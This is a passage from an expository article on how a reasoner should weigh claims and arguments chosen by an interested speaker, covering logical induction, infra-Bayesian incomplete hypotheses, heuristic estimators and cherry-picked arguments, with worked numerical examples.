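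The price of "switching wins game n" therefore approaches the correct value, 2/3. The listener learns this from the record of past games, without working out how the host chooses. Nothing guarantees the right price in the first game, or in the first few games after a host with a different rule takes over. If the host prefers door 3 whenever he has a choice, the correct probability depends on which door he opens. The listener can learn this only if the traders can tell which door he opened.

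### Changing a belief without conditioning

A listener who conditions on "x implies y" must lower its belief in x, unless it was already certain of y given x. A logical inductor need not do so. Suppose a share of x costs 50 cents and a share of y costs 25 cents when the speaker states the implication. A trader who sells x and buys y takes in 25 cents. If both sentences are true, or both are false, the payouts cancel and the trader keeps the 25 cents. If only y is true, the trader gains another dollar.

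To stop such trades, the listener must price y at least as high as x. It can lower x to 25 cents, raise y to 50 cents, or move both to a price in between. If sentences like y have usually turned out to be theorems, the traders who bought them will have more money to bid up y, and the speaker may have little effect on the price of x.

nostalgebraist (2017), a blogger who wrote a long criticism of Bayesianism, calculated what happens when a listener conditions on a chain of implications. The listener starts by giving each of several unrelated claims a probability of 70%, then learns that the first implies the second, the second implies the third, and so on.

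| Number of claims in the chain | Probability of the last claim |
|---|---|
| 3 | 95% |
| 5 | 99% |
| 10 | 99.988% |

nostalgebraist was less worried about adversaries than about such runs of implications turning up by chance. A logical inductor that priced every claim in the chain at 70 cents would not have to change any of these prices. The implications require only that no claim cost more than the one after it. It would have to correct its prices for combinations, such as "the first claim is true and the second is false".

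The philosopher Richard Jeffrey used the name "radical probabilism" for the view that people can rationally change their beliefs without learning a statement for certain and conditioning on it. In his example, a person looks at a piece of cloth by candlelight and raises the probability that it is green from 30% to 70%. The person may be unable to state anything they learned with certainty that explains the change. Demski, who defends this view, considers logical inductors an example of it.

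Radical probabilism still limits how beliefs may change. A listener who expects to lower its belief in x tomorrow should lower it today. *Logical Induction* proves an approximate version of this. For any efficiently generated series of sentences, the probability the listener gives the nth sentence on day n approaches, as n grows, the probability it expects to give that sentence on a chosen later day. The listener also learns to trust its later self. If it supposes that it will later consider a sentence more than 95% likely, it gives that sentence a probability of about 95% or more now.

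Demski wanted a reasoner to defer to its later self, and these theorems come close to guaranteeing that, but only in the long run. They give little guidance on how a particular statement should change a particular price. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that the way their algorithm updates its beliefs is "not very transparent" and that a more principled account may be possible.

### How long must the listener wait?

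The criterion gives no protection before any particular date. *Logical Induction* proves that a logical inductor is still a logical inductor if all its prices on day 23 are set to 0. The same holds for changes to the prices on the first billion days, because the criterion rules out only unlimited profit. A speaker could therefore control every price throughout a listener's working life, and the listener would still satisfy the criterion.

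The logical induction algorithm limits the total number of swings. A participant in the online discussion *some criticisms of the logical induction paper* pointed out that each trader's starting wealth limits how much it can ever win. This limits how many mistakes the listener can make, but not when it makes them.

The construction limits how many times the price of x can swing between 0.3 and 0.7. The combined trader includes a copy of the kth trader on the list, with a $1 budget and a weight of 1/2ᵏ⁺¹. The combined trader never gains more than $1, and its other parts can lose at most $2 between them, so this copy can gain at most 3 × 2ᵏ⁺¹ dollars. If the kth trader is the one that bets against these swings, it gains at least 20 cents each time, so the price can make only about 30 × 2ᵏ full swings.

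This is about 31,000 swings for the tenth trader and 4 × 10³¹ for the hundredth. The trader's program has to specify x, and there are about 10³⁰ programs of 100 bits, so the trader that protects a typical sentence may be very far down the list. Another suggestion in the discussion was to halve a trader's weight for each extra bit in its program. A trader with a 100-bit program would then allow about 4 × 10³¹ swings, which is far fewer than under the original weighting but still too many to be useful in practice.

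No program can compute in advance how long the listener must wait, even for theorems. Suppose a program could compute, for any theorem and any level below $1, a deadline after which the theorem's price stays above that level. Given an arbitrary sentence, we could then search simultaneously for a proof and for a level below $1 that the price falls below after that level's deadline. If the sentence is a theorem, the first search succeeds. If not, its price settles below $1, so the second search succeeds. We could therefore always find out whether a sentence is a theorem, which no program can do.

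The participants disagreed about how much this matters. One said that much of theoretical computer science consists of results about the limit, and that the algorithm is meant to show that the goals can be achieved at all. Another replied that such results are encouraging only when similar methods tend to work well in a reasonable time. This participant thought an efficient approximation might compute each day's prices quickly but never get through enough days for the prices to become accurate.

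Others defended the lack of a single deadline for all traders. If exactly one of 1,000 statements is true and the listener has no reason to favour any of them, it should price each at about a tenth of a cent. A trader with the right answer written into its program can then multiply its money by 1,000. With more statements it could multiply its money even further, so no listener can limit every trader's success by a fixed date. A Bayesian also takes longer to notice a complicated pattern than a simple one.

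A listener facing a speaker today needs to know how far its current beliefs could be wrong, and the theorems don't bound that error. The defenders are right, though, that no method can set a deadline for learning every pattern.

Each day's prices also take far too long to compute. Step 4 tries one list of prices after another and checks each against all the relevant combinations of true and false. For ten sentences priced in whole cents, there are about 10²⁰ lists to try. A participant who used logical induction in their research doubted that any practical method would look much like the algorithm, partly because such prices are hard to find.

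nostalgebraist remarked that logical inductors do not solve the main problem with Bayesianism, which is that real reasoners never have a complete list of hypotheses together with all the logical relations between them. Building such a list takes effort, and the reasoner has to decide whether the effort is worthwhile. Logical induction answers part of this objection, because a logical inductor can price sentences before it knows how they are related. It does not help with the cost. *Logical Induction* acknowledges that its algorithm does not "think about what to think about".

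Eisenstat's prior is also infeasible to compute, but it has different strengths:

| | Eisenstat's prior | Logical inductor |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in an unsettled sentence on a given day | Always within fixed bounds, though often very weak ones | Could be anything from 0 to 1 |
| Belief in the limit | Settles at a value that does not depend on the order of the statements | Settles, but the criterion allows the value to depend on the order |
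| After many examples of a regularity | Expects it in the next case only if a statement connects the cases | Learns to expect it, if an efficient trader could profit from it |

nostalgebraist gives an example of what Eisenstat's prior misses. Many computer scientists doubt that P = NP, the claim that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. One reason is that so many ways in which it could have been true have failed. Eisenstat's prior treats what it hears as random draws from the statements that are still consistent, so it has difficulty accounting for this kind of reasoning. A logical inductor could learn it if similar failures had usually been followed by a disproof, although one famous conjecture provides no such series of cases.

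### From beliefs to decisions

Caspar Oesterheld, Abram Demski and Vincent Conitzer extended this approach to choices in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023). Their agent faces a sequence of decisions, and efficiently computable hypotheses recommend options and promise rewards. The agent must test each hypothesis infinitely often and follow those that keep their promises. It learns to value a bet on unpredictable digits of π at its average payoff, much as a logical inductor learns the digits' frequency. The theory also covers games in which other players predict the agent, so the agent's environment can respond to how it reasons, just as a speaker can respond to the listener's prices. Its guarantees also concern the long run.

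Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, suggests using logical induction when two programs can read each other's code before deciding whether to cooperate. One program might look for a proof that the other will cooperate, but it may have to act before finding one. In the meantime, a logical inductor would give it a probability that the other program will cooperate. The first program would still need some assurance that this probability was accurate by the time it had to choose.

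## Can the listener use hypotheses that predict only part of what it will hear?

A listener can learn that a speaker is honest without working out everything the speaker will ever say, if its hypotheses are allowed to leave most of what it will hear unpredicted. Vanessa Kosoy, a learning theorist at the Technion in Haifa, proposed this in reply to Demski's 2020 argument. She was the commenter who traced the problem to the word "ever" in the claim that whatever the speaker will ever say is true.

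### Alice, Bob and Carol

Kosoy restated the problem as a game in which Bob asks Alice, the listener, mathematical questions and rewards her for correct answers. Carol, the speaker, volunteers questions with their answers, which help Alice only if they are relevant to something Bob asks.

Suppose Carol follows a simple program that searches through the proofs of Peano arithmetic (PA), answering "yes" for each theorem it finds and "no" for the theorem's negation. Alice might notice that Carol's answers are always correct, and she might also work out Carol's program. It seems that a limited reasoner could easily make each discovery.

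But no program can compute a Bayesian hypothesis that contains both Carol's program and her honesty, because the hypothesis would already have to give the right answer to every question that Carol will ever reach. Demski liked the example and compared it to the problem of representing someone who relies on results from outside their own mind, such as those from a calculator or a notepad.

### A hypothesis as a set

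An ordinary hypothesis is a single probability distribution over the sequences of observations the listener might receive. An incomplete hypothesis is a convex set of such distributions, meaning a set that contains every mixture of its members. It is true if the set contains the actual distribution, so several incomplete hypotheses can be true at once.

Kosoy (2017), in *Forecasting using incomplete models*, gives the example of binary digits that arrive in pairs, where the second digit of each pair copies the first. The first digits may come from a source far too complicated for the listener to model. The hypothesis is the set of all distributions that satisfy a single constraint, that the copying never fails. In another example, each observation is 0, 1 or 2, and each value always has a probability of at least 10%. This hypothesis covers any process seen through a sensor that gives a random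 reading 30% of the time.

The listener learns these hypotheses through betting, much as a logical inductor learns from its traders. If a forecast lies outside a closed convex set of distributions, some bet at the forecast's odds makes money on average under every distribution in the set. In the sensor example, if the forecast gives 0 a probability of 5%, a gambler can pay 5 cents for a share that is worth at least 10 cents on average.

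There may be no such bet if the set isn't convex. Suppose the hypothesis is that a coin lands heads either at most 25% of the time or at least 75% of the time. A forecast of 50% contradicts it, but a gambler who buys heads at 50 cents loses money in the first case, and one who sells loses money in the second.

Kosoy proves that for any list of incomplete hypotheses, even an infinite one, some forecaster converges with probability 1 to every hypothesis on the list that is true. In the copying example, for any fixed k, the forecaster becomes practically certain that the copying will work k pairs from now. The theorem holds even if whatever produces the first digit of each pair can see the forecasts. So a speaker who can read the listener's beliefs can't stop the listener from learning a constraint that the speaker's statements obey.

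This kind of learning is weaker than Bayesian learning. A Bayesian who has learned the right distribution can trust its forecasts arbitrarily far ahead, but Kosoy's measure of the distance between a forecast and a hypothesis gives less weight to the distant future. In the copying example, a disagreement that begins m steps from now counts for at most 1/2ᵐ.

### A thousand steps of honesty

Alice can use Carol's program if she weakens the claim about honesty to "whatever Carol says within the next 1,000 steps is true". The incomplete hypothesis then contains every distribution under which Carol follows her program and every answer to Bob's questions that she has already given, or will give within the next 1,000 steps, is correct. It doesn't constrain which questions Bob will ask or the answers to his other questions.

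To apply the hypothesis, Alice checks what Carol has said, runs Carol's program 1,000 steps ahead, and looks for Bob's question. Suppose Bob asks it at step 5,000.

| When Carol answers the question | What Alice can do |
|---|---|
| Step 300 | Repeat Carol's answer from memory |
| Step 5,600 | Find the answer by running the program ahead |
| Step 7,200 | Nothing yet, but she can answer if Bob asks again at step 6,200 or later |
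| Never | Nothing, unless she has another way to find out |

Alice could have separate hypotheses with limits of 1,000 steps, a million steps and so on, all of which are true if Carol is honest. Each takes longer to apply than the one before, but a program can apply any of them, unlike the claim with no limit.

### Why two hypotheses do not give their conjunction

Kosoy later changed the game so that Bob and Carol have the same role. Each asks a question, lets Alice answer, and then reveals the correct answer. In this version Alice can learn two incomplete hypotheses without any time limit:

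- **Honesty:** once someone has revealed the answer to a question, anyone who asks it again will reveal the same answer.
- **Carol's program:** Carol's questions and answers are the ones her program produces.

If Alice learns the first, she answers correctly whenever she has heard the question before, no matter who asked it. If she learns the second, she answers all of Carol's questions correctly, because she can run the program at Carol's pace.

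Now Bob asks a new question that Carol will reach in a million steps. Neither hypothesis is enough alone, because nobody has revealed the answer for the honesty hypothesis to use, and the hypothesis about Carol's program covers only Carol's turns. Together they determine the answer, because if the program will eventually produce "yes", Bob's answer must be "yes" too.

Suppose Alice wrongly expects "no" from Bob now and "yes" from Carol in a million steps. Her forecast exactly fits the hypothesis about Carol's program. It conflicts with the honesty hypothesis only when Carol answers, and the measure in the copying example gives almost no weight to a conflict that far in the future. So the forecast is very close to each hypothesis's set of distributions, but far from every distribution in both sets.

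Alice could try adding the conjunction to her list as a third hypothesis. Kosoy's theorem permits this, but it sets aside the question of computing cost, and no program can learn the conjunction:

1. Suppose a program could. In any game where both hypotheses hold, it would give Bob's correct answer a probability below 75% only finitely often.
2. Some game must then reach a point after which Bob can never catch the program out again, whatever he asks. Otherwise he could keep doing so for ever.
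3. From that point on, the program would give "yes" at least 75% for every theorem and at most 25% for every refutable sentence. No program can separate the two in this way.

### Deciding by the worst case

An incomplete hypothesis usually doesn't determine the expected reward of an action, so Alice needs another way to choose. In infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy and Alexander Appel began to develop in 2020, she judges a plan by its lowest expected reward under any distribution her hypothesis allows. Suppose Bob pays $1 for a correct answer, charges $1 for a wrong one, and lets Alice pass. If her hypothesis implies the answer, giving it earns her $1. If it doesn't, "yes" and "no" both have a worst case of losing $1, so she should pass.

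In *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, Appel and Kosoy (posting as Diffractor and Vanessa) call whatever picks the worst case "Murphy". If nothing is working against Alice, she does at least as well as she would in the worst case.

Updating takes more care than in the Bayesian case. Suppose one distribution in the set gave an observation a probability of 50% and another gave it 1%. If the listener updated each separately and went back to being completely unsure between them, it would ignore that the first had given the observation 50 times the probability.

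Another example from Diffractor and Vanessa shows that keeping track of those weights is still not enough. Alice sees the result of a fair coin toss and says "heads" or "tails". She doesn't know which of two games she is playing. In Copy, she earns 1 for naming the side that came up and 0 otherwise. In Reverse Heads, if the coin lands heads, she earns 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads". If it lands tails, she earns 0.5 whatever she says.

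| Plan | Expected reward in Copy | Expected reward in Reverse Heads | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always say "tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Name the side that came up | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Before the toss, the better plan is to say "tails" every time. Suppose the coin then lands heads. If Alice considers only the rewards still available, each word earns 1 in one game and 0 in the other, so she has no reason to stick to her plan.

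To agree with her earlier self, she must remember what her plan would have contributed if the coin had landed tails, which is 0.5 in Copy and 0.25 in Reverse Heads. Adding these amounts restores the figures in the table. The infra-Bayesian update therefore keeps two extra numbers with each distribution: a weight for how well it predicted the observation, and the reward expected in the cases that didn't happen. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler published an equivalent rule in 1993. The aim is close to the reflective consistency Demski wanted from a reasoner that learns mathematics.

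### How fast can the listener learn?

*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) proves results that apply after a finite number of rounds. Each hypothesis assigns every action a convex set of distributions over outcomes. In each round, the environment may pick any distribution from the true hypothesis's set, and may base its choice on everything that has happened so far.

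The forecasting method is a prediction market with one bettor for each hypothesis. Another bettor, a pessimist, makes money if the listener receives less reward than forecast. With n hypotheses, the total error of the forecasts compared with any true hypothesis is at most ln(2n/δ) with probability at least 1 − δ, regardless of the number of rounds. The error in each round is the squared Hellinger distance, a standard measure, from 0 to 1, of how far apart two distributions are.

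For example, suppose a listener has 1,000 hypotheses, consults the same speaker in every round, and always finds out whether the speaker's statement was correct. Suppose also that one of the hypotheses is true, and it is that each statement has at least a 90% chance of being correct. With 99% probability, the listener's total error is at most ln(200,000), or about 12.2. Each forecast of 50% or less adds at least 0.106 to that total, so the listener will make at most 115 such forecasts. The speaker can't raise this limit by adapting to the forecasts. The logical induction criterion gives no comparable limit.

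The hypotheses in this result are simpler than the hypothesis about honesty. They set the same limits in every round, so they can't require Carol to agree with something Bob said in an earlier round, unless a "round" is a whole episode containing both statements.

Appel and Kosoy also measure how well the listener acts by its regret, which is the total reward it could have guaranteed by knowing the true hypothesis, minus its expected total reward. In one setting, the listener plays T episodes of H steps each, with S possible situations and A possible actions. If the rewards satisfy a condition on their expected total, the regret is at most of order H√(S³AT), ignoring logarithmic factors. The bound on average regret per episode therefore shrinks like 1/√T, so playing 100 times as many episodes cuts it to about a tenth. The best earlier bound would fall only to about a fifth.

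Their method is not computationally efficient, and they leave open whether an efficient one could also achieve regret of order √T. The post *new paper infra bayesian decision estimation theory*, which announces the paper, adds that a fuller treatment of logical uncertainty would need "metacognition", or reasoning about one's own reasoning.

Some collections of incomplete hypotheses are too varied to learn. *Ambiguous Online Learning* (Kosoy, 2025) studies a learner that may give several answers at once. Its prediction counts as correct if it includes the right answer and nothing that the true hypothesis rules out. Depending on the collection, the best upper bound on the learner's mistakes over N rounds is roughly constant, grows like √N, or grows like N. If it grows like N, the learner may keep making mistakes at about the same rate however many rounds it plays.

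Preparing for the worst can also hurt performance. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) compares agents that don't know whether their world is safe or contains traps. When most worlds were risky and the Bayesian agent's starting probabilities reflected this, it behaved almost exactly like the infra-Bayesian agent, which didn't assign a probability to the world being risky. In a relatively safe setting, the infra-Bayesian agent had substantially higher regret than the Bayesian one. A listener that always prepared for a hostile speaker would probably also have higher regret when the speaker was indifferent.

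### Does Alice believe that Carol is honest?

Demski's reservation about time-limited honesty was that it prevents Alice from even suspecting that Carol is perfectly honest. To an outside observer, Alice seems to be approximating that belief, but none of her hypotheses describes a speaker who is honest forever. Demski found this philosophically unsatisfying and thought it might be a concern for AI alignment.

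He suggested a test in which Alice, after getting one of Bob's questions wrong, is asked to bet on what Carol would say if Carol ever reached that question. If the correct answer was "yes", anyone who believed Carol was honest would bet on "yes". But the 1,000-step hypothesis doesn't predict Carol's answer if she won't reach the question for a million steps.

Kosoy's symmetrical game provides an answer. In that game, an Alice who has learned the honesty hypothesis expects Carol to repeat any answer Bob has revealed, however long Carol takes to reach the question. Alice would pass Demski's test, and her hypothesis has no time limit.

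Kosoy proposed that believing a claim means behaving as well as possible given that claim, so Alice can believe in either Carol's honesty or Carol's program, but not both together. Another participant still found this puzzling, because they thought that if Alice really believed the right program for Carol, she should know everything Carol will ever say.

The puzzle arises because "behaving as well as possible" depends on what the game requires of Alice. Carol's questions come one at a time, so Alice can get a perfect score by running the program at Carol's pace. If Bob could ask whether Carol will ever answer "yes" to a given sentence, Alice would need to know whether the sentence is a theorem, and she would fail on some sentences even with the right program.

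## How should arguments short of proof be weighed when an interested party picks them?

A speaker who cannot prove a conjecture may still have good reasons to believe it, and much of what mathematicians know about open problems consists of such reasons. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, sampled from Wikipedia's 105 pages on unsolved problems in number theory. They estimated that they could find a convincing argument from probability for more than 75% of the conjectures. They warned against taking this figure too seriously. Nobody has defined which arguments of this kind are valid, so they could not tell how often equally good ones support false conclusions.

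A listener who ignored every argument short of proof would have little evidence to use. But an interested speaker can build a one-sided case from arguments that are each sound.

### Counting twin primes

Nobody has proved the twin prime conjecture, but we can easily estimate how common twin primes (pairs such as 11 and 13) are. Just above one billion, about one number in 20.7 is prime. If x being prime had no bearing on whether x + 2 is prime, both would be prime about once in every 20.7 × 20.7 ≈ 429 numbers, and a million consecutive numbers there would contain about 2,330 pairs.

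Christiano and his co-authors call this assumption the presumption of independence. If we have probabilities for A and B but know nothing about how they are related, we multiply them to estimate the probability of both. We revise the estimate if we learn from an argument that they are related. The mathematician Terence Tao had described the principle in much the same form in 2012.

For twin primes, a speaker could point out several relations. If x is an odd prime, x + 2 is also odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. But a prime x above 3 leaves a remainder of 1 or 2 when divided by 3, and if the remainder is 1, 3 divides x + 2. So x + 2 is a multiple of 3 half the time, compared with a third of the time for an ordinary number. Larger primes have similar but smaller effects.

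| Relation taken into account | Effect | Estimated pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 2,330 |
| Divisibility by 2 | × 2 | 4,660 |
| Divisibility by 3 | × 3/4 | 3,490 |
| Divisibility by 5 | × 15/16 | 3,270 |
| Divisibility by all larger primes | × 0.94 | 3,070 |

A speaker can raise or lower the listener's estimate without saying anything false. One who wants a high estimate can mention only the first relation, which leaves the listener at 4,660. One who wants a low estimate can mention every relation except the first, which gives about 1,540.

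The method can also assign a probability of 1 to a false claim, such as the claim that infinitely many pairs of consecutive numbers are both prime. It again predicts about 2,330 such pairs per million, but one of any two consecutive numbers is even, so 2 and 3 are the only pair. Christiano and colleagues explain that these probabilities account for uncertainty from chance, but not for the possibility that someone will notice a new relation.

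### A procedure for weighing arguments

A proof checker takes a statement and a purported proof, and accepts or rejects the proof. A heuristic estimator is similar but handles weaker arguments. It takes a precisely defined quantity and a list of arguments, and returns an estimate of the quantity. It takes several arguments at once because any of them may need to be corrected in light of another. In his thesis, *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), Eric Neyman describes the goal as one framework for a very large class of arguments, instead of a separate method for each kind of problem.

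Christiano and colleagues want an estimator to have six properties:

- **Constants:** its estimate of a fixed number is that number.
- **Linearity:** its estimate of a sum is the sum of its estimates, and doubling a quantity doubles the estimate.
- **Respect for proofs:** a proof that a quantity is not negative can be turned into an argument that keeps the estimate from being negative, whatever other arguments the estimator receives.
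- **Irrelevant arguments:** these do not change the estimate.
- **Repetition and order:** repeating or rearranging the arguments does not change the estimate either.
- **Presumption of independence:** it multiplies its estimates of two quantities to estimate their product, unless an argument gives a reason to think they are related.

Linearity rules out some procedures, such as always estimating a quantity as the midpoint of its proven range. Suppose A and B are each 0 or 1, but are too hard to compute. The midpoint rule would give each of the four possible combinations a probability of 1/2, so the probabilities would add up to 2 instead of 1.

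The fifth property means that a speaker gains nothing by choosing the order of a fixed set of arguments, though the speaker can still choose which arguments to include.

In 2022 the authors knew of no estimator with all six properties. Their best attempt, cumulant propagation, has every property except respect for proofs. It tracks the correlations that the arguments point out and treats all others as zero. For example, suppose X, Y and Z each have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and the listener has heard that the correlation is 0.9 between X and Y and also between Y and Z. If nobody mentions the correlation between X and Z, the method estimates the average of (X − 2Y + Z)² as −1.2, although a square can't be negative. A correlation of 0.81 between X and Z would be a better guess and gives 0.42. In harder cases, the authors did not know how to fill such gaps without an exponential increase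 in computing time.

### Ten terms

A listener that reaches an impossible answer can at least tell that something is missing, but most omissions don't lead to impossible answers. Suppose a quantity is the sum of ten terms, each the probability that both switches in a pair are on. Each switch is on half the time. If the listener knows of no relation between the switches, it estimates each term at 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and the total at 2.5.

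The switches always match in five of the pairs, so each of those terms is 0.5. They never match in the other five, so each of those terms is 0. The true total is 2.5, the same as the listener's first estimate.

| Pairs the listener has heard about | Estimate of the total |
|---|---|
| None | 2.5 |
| The five that match | 5 × 0.5 + 5 × 0.25 = 3.75 |
| The five that are opposite | 5 × 0 + 5 × 0.25 = 1.25 |
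| All ten | 2.5 |

A speaker who wants a high estimate proves that the first five pairs match and says nothing about the rest. Each proof is valid but moves the estimate another 0.25 away from the truth. An opponent who points out the other five pairs brings the estimate back to 2.5.

Christiano and colleagues deliberately did not require every valid argument to improve the estimate, because they think even an ideal reasoner could not achieve this. They think an estimator should replace its guess for a term when someone calculates that term, as the listener does here. A listener that also generalised from the five matching pairs would expect the others to match and would move its estimate towards 5. Christiano and colleagues are mainly interested in estimators that don't generalise this way, since they want estimates based on the structure of a problem and not on a sample. When an interested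 speaker picks the sample, not generalising also limits how far the speaker can mislead the listener.

The listener could do better if it knew how the speaker chose what to say, as in the case where a speaker showed it 30 favourable factorisations out of 100. Suppose the listener first thinks matching and opposite pairs are equally common, then hears about five matching pairs.

| What the listener believes | Estimate for each unmentioned pair | Total |
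|---|---|---|
| The speaker's choice doesn't matter | 0.25 | 3.75 |
| Half of all pairs are unrelated, and the speaker reports the half of the matching pairs for which it finds proofs | 0.21 | 3.57 |
| Half of all pairs are unrelated, and the speaker reports every matching pair | 0.17 | 3.33 |
| No pairs are unrelated, and the speaker reports every matching pair | 0 | 2.5 |

How much the listener should correct depends on how good the speaker is at finding proofs and how many relations there are to find, and the listener may not know either.

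### When hearing more does not help

With only ten terms, the listener reaches the truth once it has heard all of them. Christiano and colleagues show that this can fail when there are infinitely many. In one example, the xth term is either plus or minus 1/x^(2/3), and the listener can learn each sign only by calculating it. The signs behave like coin flips, so the sum almost certainly converges, with a standard deviation of about 1.9. But the positive terms alone add up to infinity, and the negative terms to minus infinity. A speaker who reveals only positive terms needs roughly 200 of them to raise the estimate to 10, and can later lower it with negative terms.

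The speaker can keep the listener's beliefs swinging forever even if the answer has proven limits. Suppose we cut the sum off at −1 and 1. If the terms revealed so far add up to −100, the listener will be nearly certain that the answer is −1, because the remaining terms almost never add up to +99 or more. The speaker can then reveal enough positive terms to make the listener nearly certain that the answer is 1, and then switch back. Demski's troll caused the same kind of endless swing by stating theorems.

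Hearing both sides is not always enough either, because equal time favours the side whose individual arguments are stronger. Suppose there are 300 terms, 100 worth +2 and 200 worth −1, for a total of 0. Two speakers with opposite aims take turns revealing one term each. After 100 turns each, the estimate is 200 − 100 = +100, and the speaker arguing for a low total needs another 100 turns alone to bring it back to 0. In the infinite version that Christiano and colleagues describe, the stronger side never runs out of terms and the estimate rises without limit.

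They conclude that a listener who receives arguments from an untrusted source needs beliefs about how the source selected them. For example, if the speaker presented the strongest argument available, the listener should also consider that there was no stronger one. A heuristic estimator can't do this because it makes no assumptions about selection. They still regard its estimates as reasonable when nobody has cherry-picked the arguments.

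They also hope that the worst failures affect only badly behaved quantities. For twin primes, they want stronger protection, so that once an estimator has been given the right argument, no further arguments, however misleading, move its estimate far. This seems achievable at least for the relations in the twin-prime table. If the estimator has already taken every prime into account, a speaker who points out that x + 2 is odd adds no information. They say that subtler cherry-picking would call the whole project into question if it could upset the estimates of arbitrary quantities.

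### Predictable errors

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) proposed the further principle that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors, in *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*. Their example is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101 through √120. Before any calculation, the expected value of each digit is 4.5, so the estimate is 90. A proof that the first digit is 5 raises the estimate to 90.5, and a proof that the second is 4 brings it back to 90. After all 20 proofs, the estimate is 78, the correct sum.

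They express the principle as two conditions. The first, iterated estimation, applies when the estimator has received some arguments and estimates what its estimate would be after receiving certain others as well. The answer should be its current estimate:

G(G(Y, given all the arguments), given some of them) = G(Y, given some of them)

Here G is the estimator and Y is the quantity it estimates. Before receiving the proof about √101, G should expect its next estimate of Y to be 90. Logical inductors approximately satisfy a similar condition in the long run.

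The second condition, error orthogonality, also rules out errors that the estimator could predict from its own estimates. Suppose that estimates of 100 were usually 5 too high and estimates of 80 were usually 5 too low. If both were equally common, the errors would average zero, but the estimator could still improve by moving every estimate towards 90. In symbols, the condition is:

G((Y − G(Y, given all the arguments)) × G(X, given some of them), given some of them) = 0

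X can be any quantity, and the two mentions of "some of them" may refer to different selections from the arguments.

Both conditions fix the arguments in advance, so neither covers arguments that the speaker chooses to show. Suppose the listener in the example with ten pairs knows that each pair is equally likely to be matching or opposite, and that the speaker will report every matching pair. On average there will be five matching pairs, so the listener can predict that an estimate based on independence will rise from 2.5 to an average of 3.75. If the listener instead counted 0.5 for each reported pair and 0 for each unreported pair, the estimate would still average 2.5.

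The first condition does suggest a way to detect selection. If the speaker picked pairs without regard to their effect, each report would be as likely to lower the estimate as to raise it, and five increases in a row would have only a 1/32 chance. Arguments that nobody has selected tend to point both ways. In 2022, for example, Christiano and colleagues estimated the chance that, among positive whole numbers, a fourth power is the sum of two others, setting aside the proof that this is impossible. Successive corrections took the estimate from 2.8% to 2.3%, then 1.4%, 1.7% and 2.2%. A speaker who wanted a low figure could have stopped at 1.4%.

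As of October 2024, Christiano and colleagues still described the heuristic estimator as a hypothetical algorithm, so there was no satisfactory one to test against the two conditions. They also worried that an estimator could satisfy the conditions just by recognising any question about its own later estimate and returning its current one. They did not know whether an estimator could do this while also satisfying linearity and respect for proofs. If so, the conditions do little to narrow the search.

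They therefore tried replacing self-prediction with an accuracy test, which requires errors to average zero over a specified range of problems and to be uncorrelated with certain simple predictors. One of their test cases is the permanent of a square table of numbers, which for a two-by-two table is the sum of the products along the two diagonals. The row totals, the column totals and the grand total each give a quick estimate, and ordinary statistical regression combines these into one that passes the test. But for a table with 10 and 0.1 in the first row and 0.1 and 0.1 in the second, the permanent is 10 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 1.01, while the combined estimate is about −10.7, even though every number in the table is positive.

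In their other test case, they proved that finding the exact weights for such a combination is at least as hard as a large family of counting problems with no known fast method. They concluded that the accuracy approach was unlikely to succeed.

### Refusing to be persuaded

A listener could also discount persuasive arguments that it can't check. In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, Scott Alexander (2013) describes a friend's complaint that job applicants lacked the basic skill of believing arguments, meaning accepting the conclusion of a valid argument even if it is unpopular or inconvenient. Alexander thought this skill could do a lot of harm. In subjects he knew little about, such as ancient history, he found both eccentric theories and their rebuttals convincing, so being convinced by an argument was almost no evidence that it was right.

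This policy can follow from ordinary updating. Suppose a listener assigns a claim a 1% probability and expects to hear a persuasive argument for it 90% of the time if it is true.

| Chance of hearing an equally persuasive argument if the claim is false | Probability of the claim after hearing one |
|---|---|
| 90% | 1% |
| 30% | 3% |
| 1% | 48% |

The listener is right to ignore the argument in the first row, but doing so in the last row would mean dismissing a claim that is about as likely to be true as false. Ignoring arguments therefore works worst where good arguments can rarely be found for false claims, and accepting them works worst where clever people can argue for anything.

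Two old problems in number theory show that a listener can go wrong either by trusting such an argument or by dismissing it. The presumption of independence predicts that some positive cube is almost certainly the sum of two others, with about three examples expected among numbers up to a million. There are none, because any large solution would have to come from a smaller one, and there are no small ones. A listener that trusted the argument would have been almost certain of something false. In 1769, Leonhard Euler conjectured that three positive fourth powers never add up to another. A similar argument predicts infinitely many, very sparse counterexamples. Mathematicians found one in 1988, so a listener that had dismissed the argument and deferred to Euler would have been wrong.

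When the listener can check each argument but not whether the speaker has left any out, it can accept the arguments and still be suspicious of the selection. In the example with ten pairs, accepting the speaker's five proofs and ignoring the selection gives 3.75, while refusing to listen gives 2.5. The true total there happens to be 2.5, but if the unmentioned pairs had been unrelated, it would have been 3.75, and refusing would have meant ignoring five good proofs. The listener can verify that five pairs match, so it should count them at 0.5 each and apply its suspicion only to the other five.

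If the listener can't check even the individual steps of an argument, it has no verified steps to separate from the rest, and Alexander's policy is more attractive. But a speaker can exploit that policy too. To keep the listener from believing a true claim, the speaker only has to give enough persuasive arguments for false claims that the listener stops trusting any argument on the subject.

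## Can a weak listener question a stronger speaker so that selection does no harm?

A weak listener can prevent much of the harm by choosing the questions itself, if the speaker has to answer them. Take the speaker who factored 100 numbers and showed 30 that all had an even number of prime factors. Suppose the listener instead picks 30 of the numbers at random, and the speaker gives the factors of every one. The choice of numbers no longer depends on their factors, so the naive update is right. If 16 of the 30 have an even number of prime factors (+1) and 14 have an odd number (−1), the listener treats the other 70 as fair coin flips and puts the probability of a positive total at about 55%.

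The speaker might refuse to factor some of the numbers. A listener who knows that the speaker has all the factorisations can count each refusal as a −1, just as a buyer can assume the worst about a silent seller.

Random sampling still leaves the listener unsure about the 70 numbers it didn't ask about. With better questions, it can check an exact claim about far more cases than it could examine.

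### Random questions

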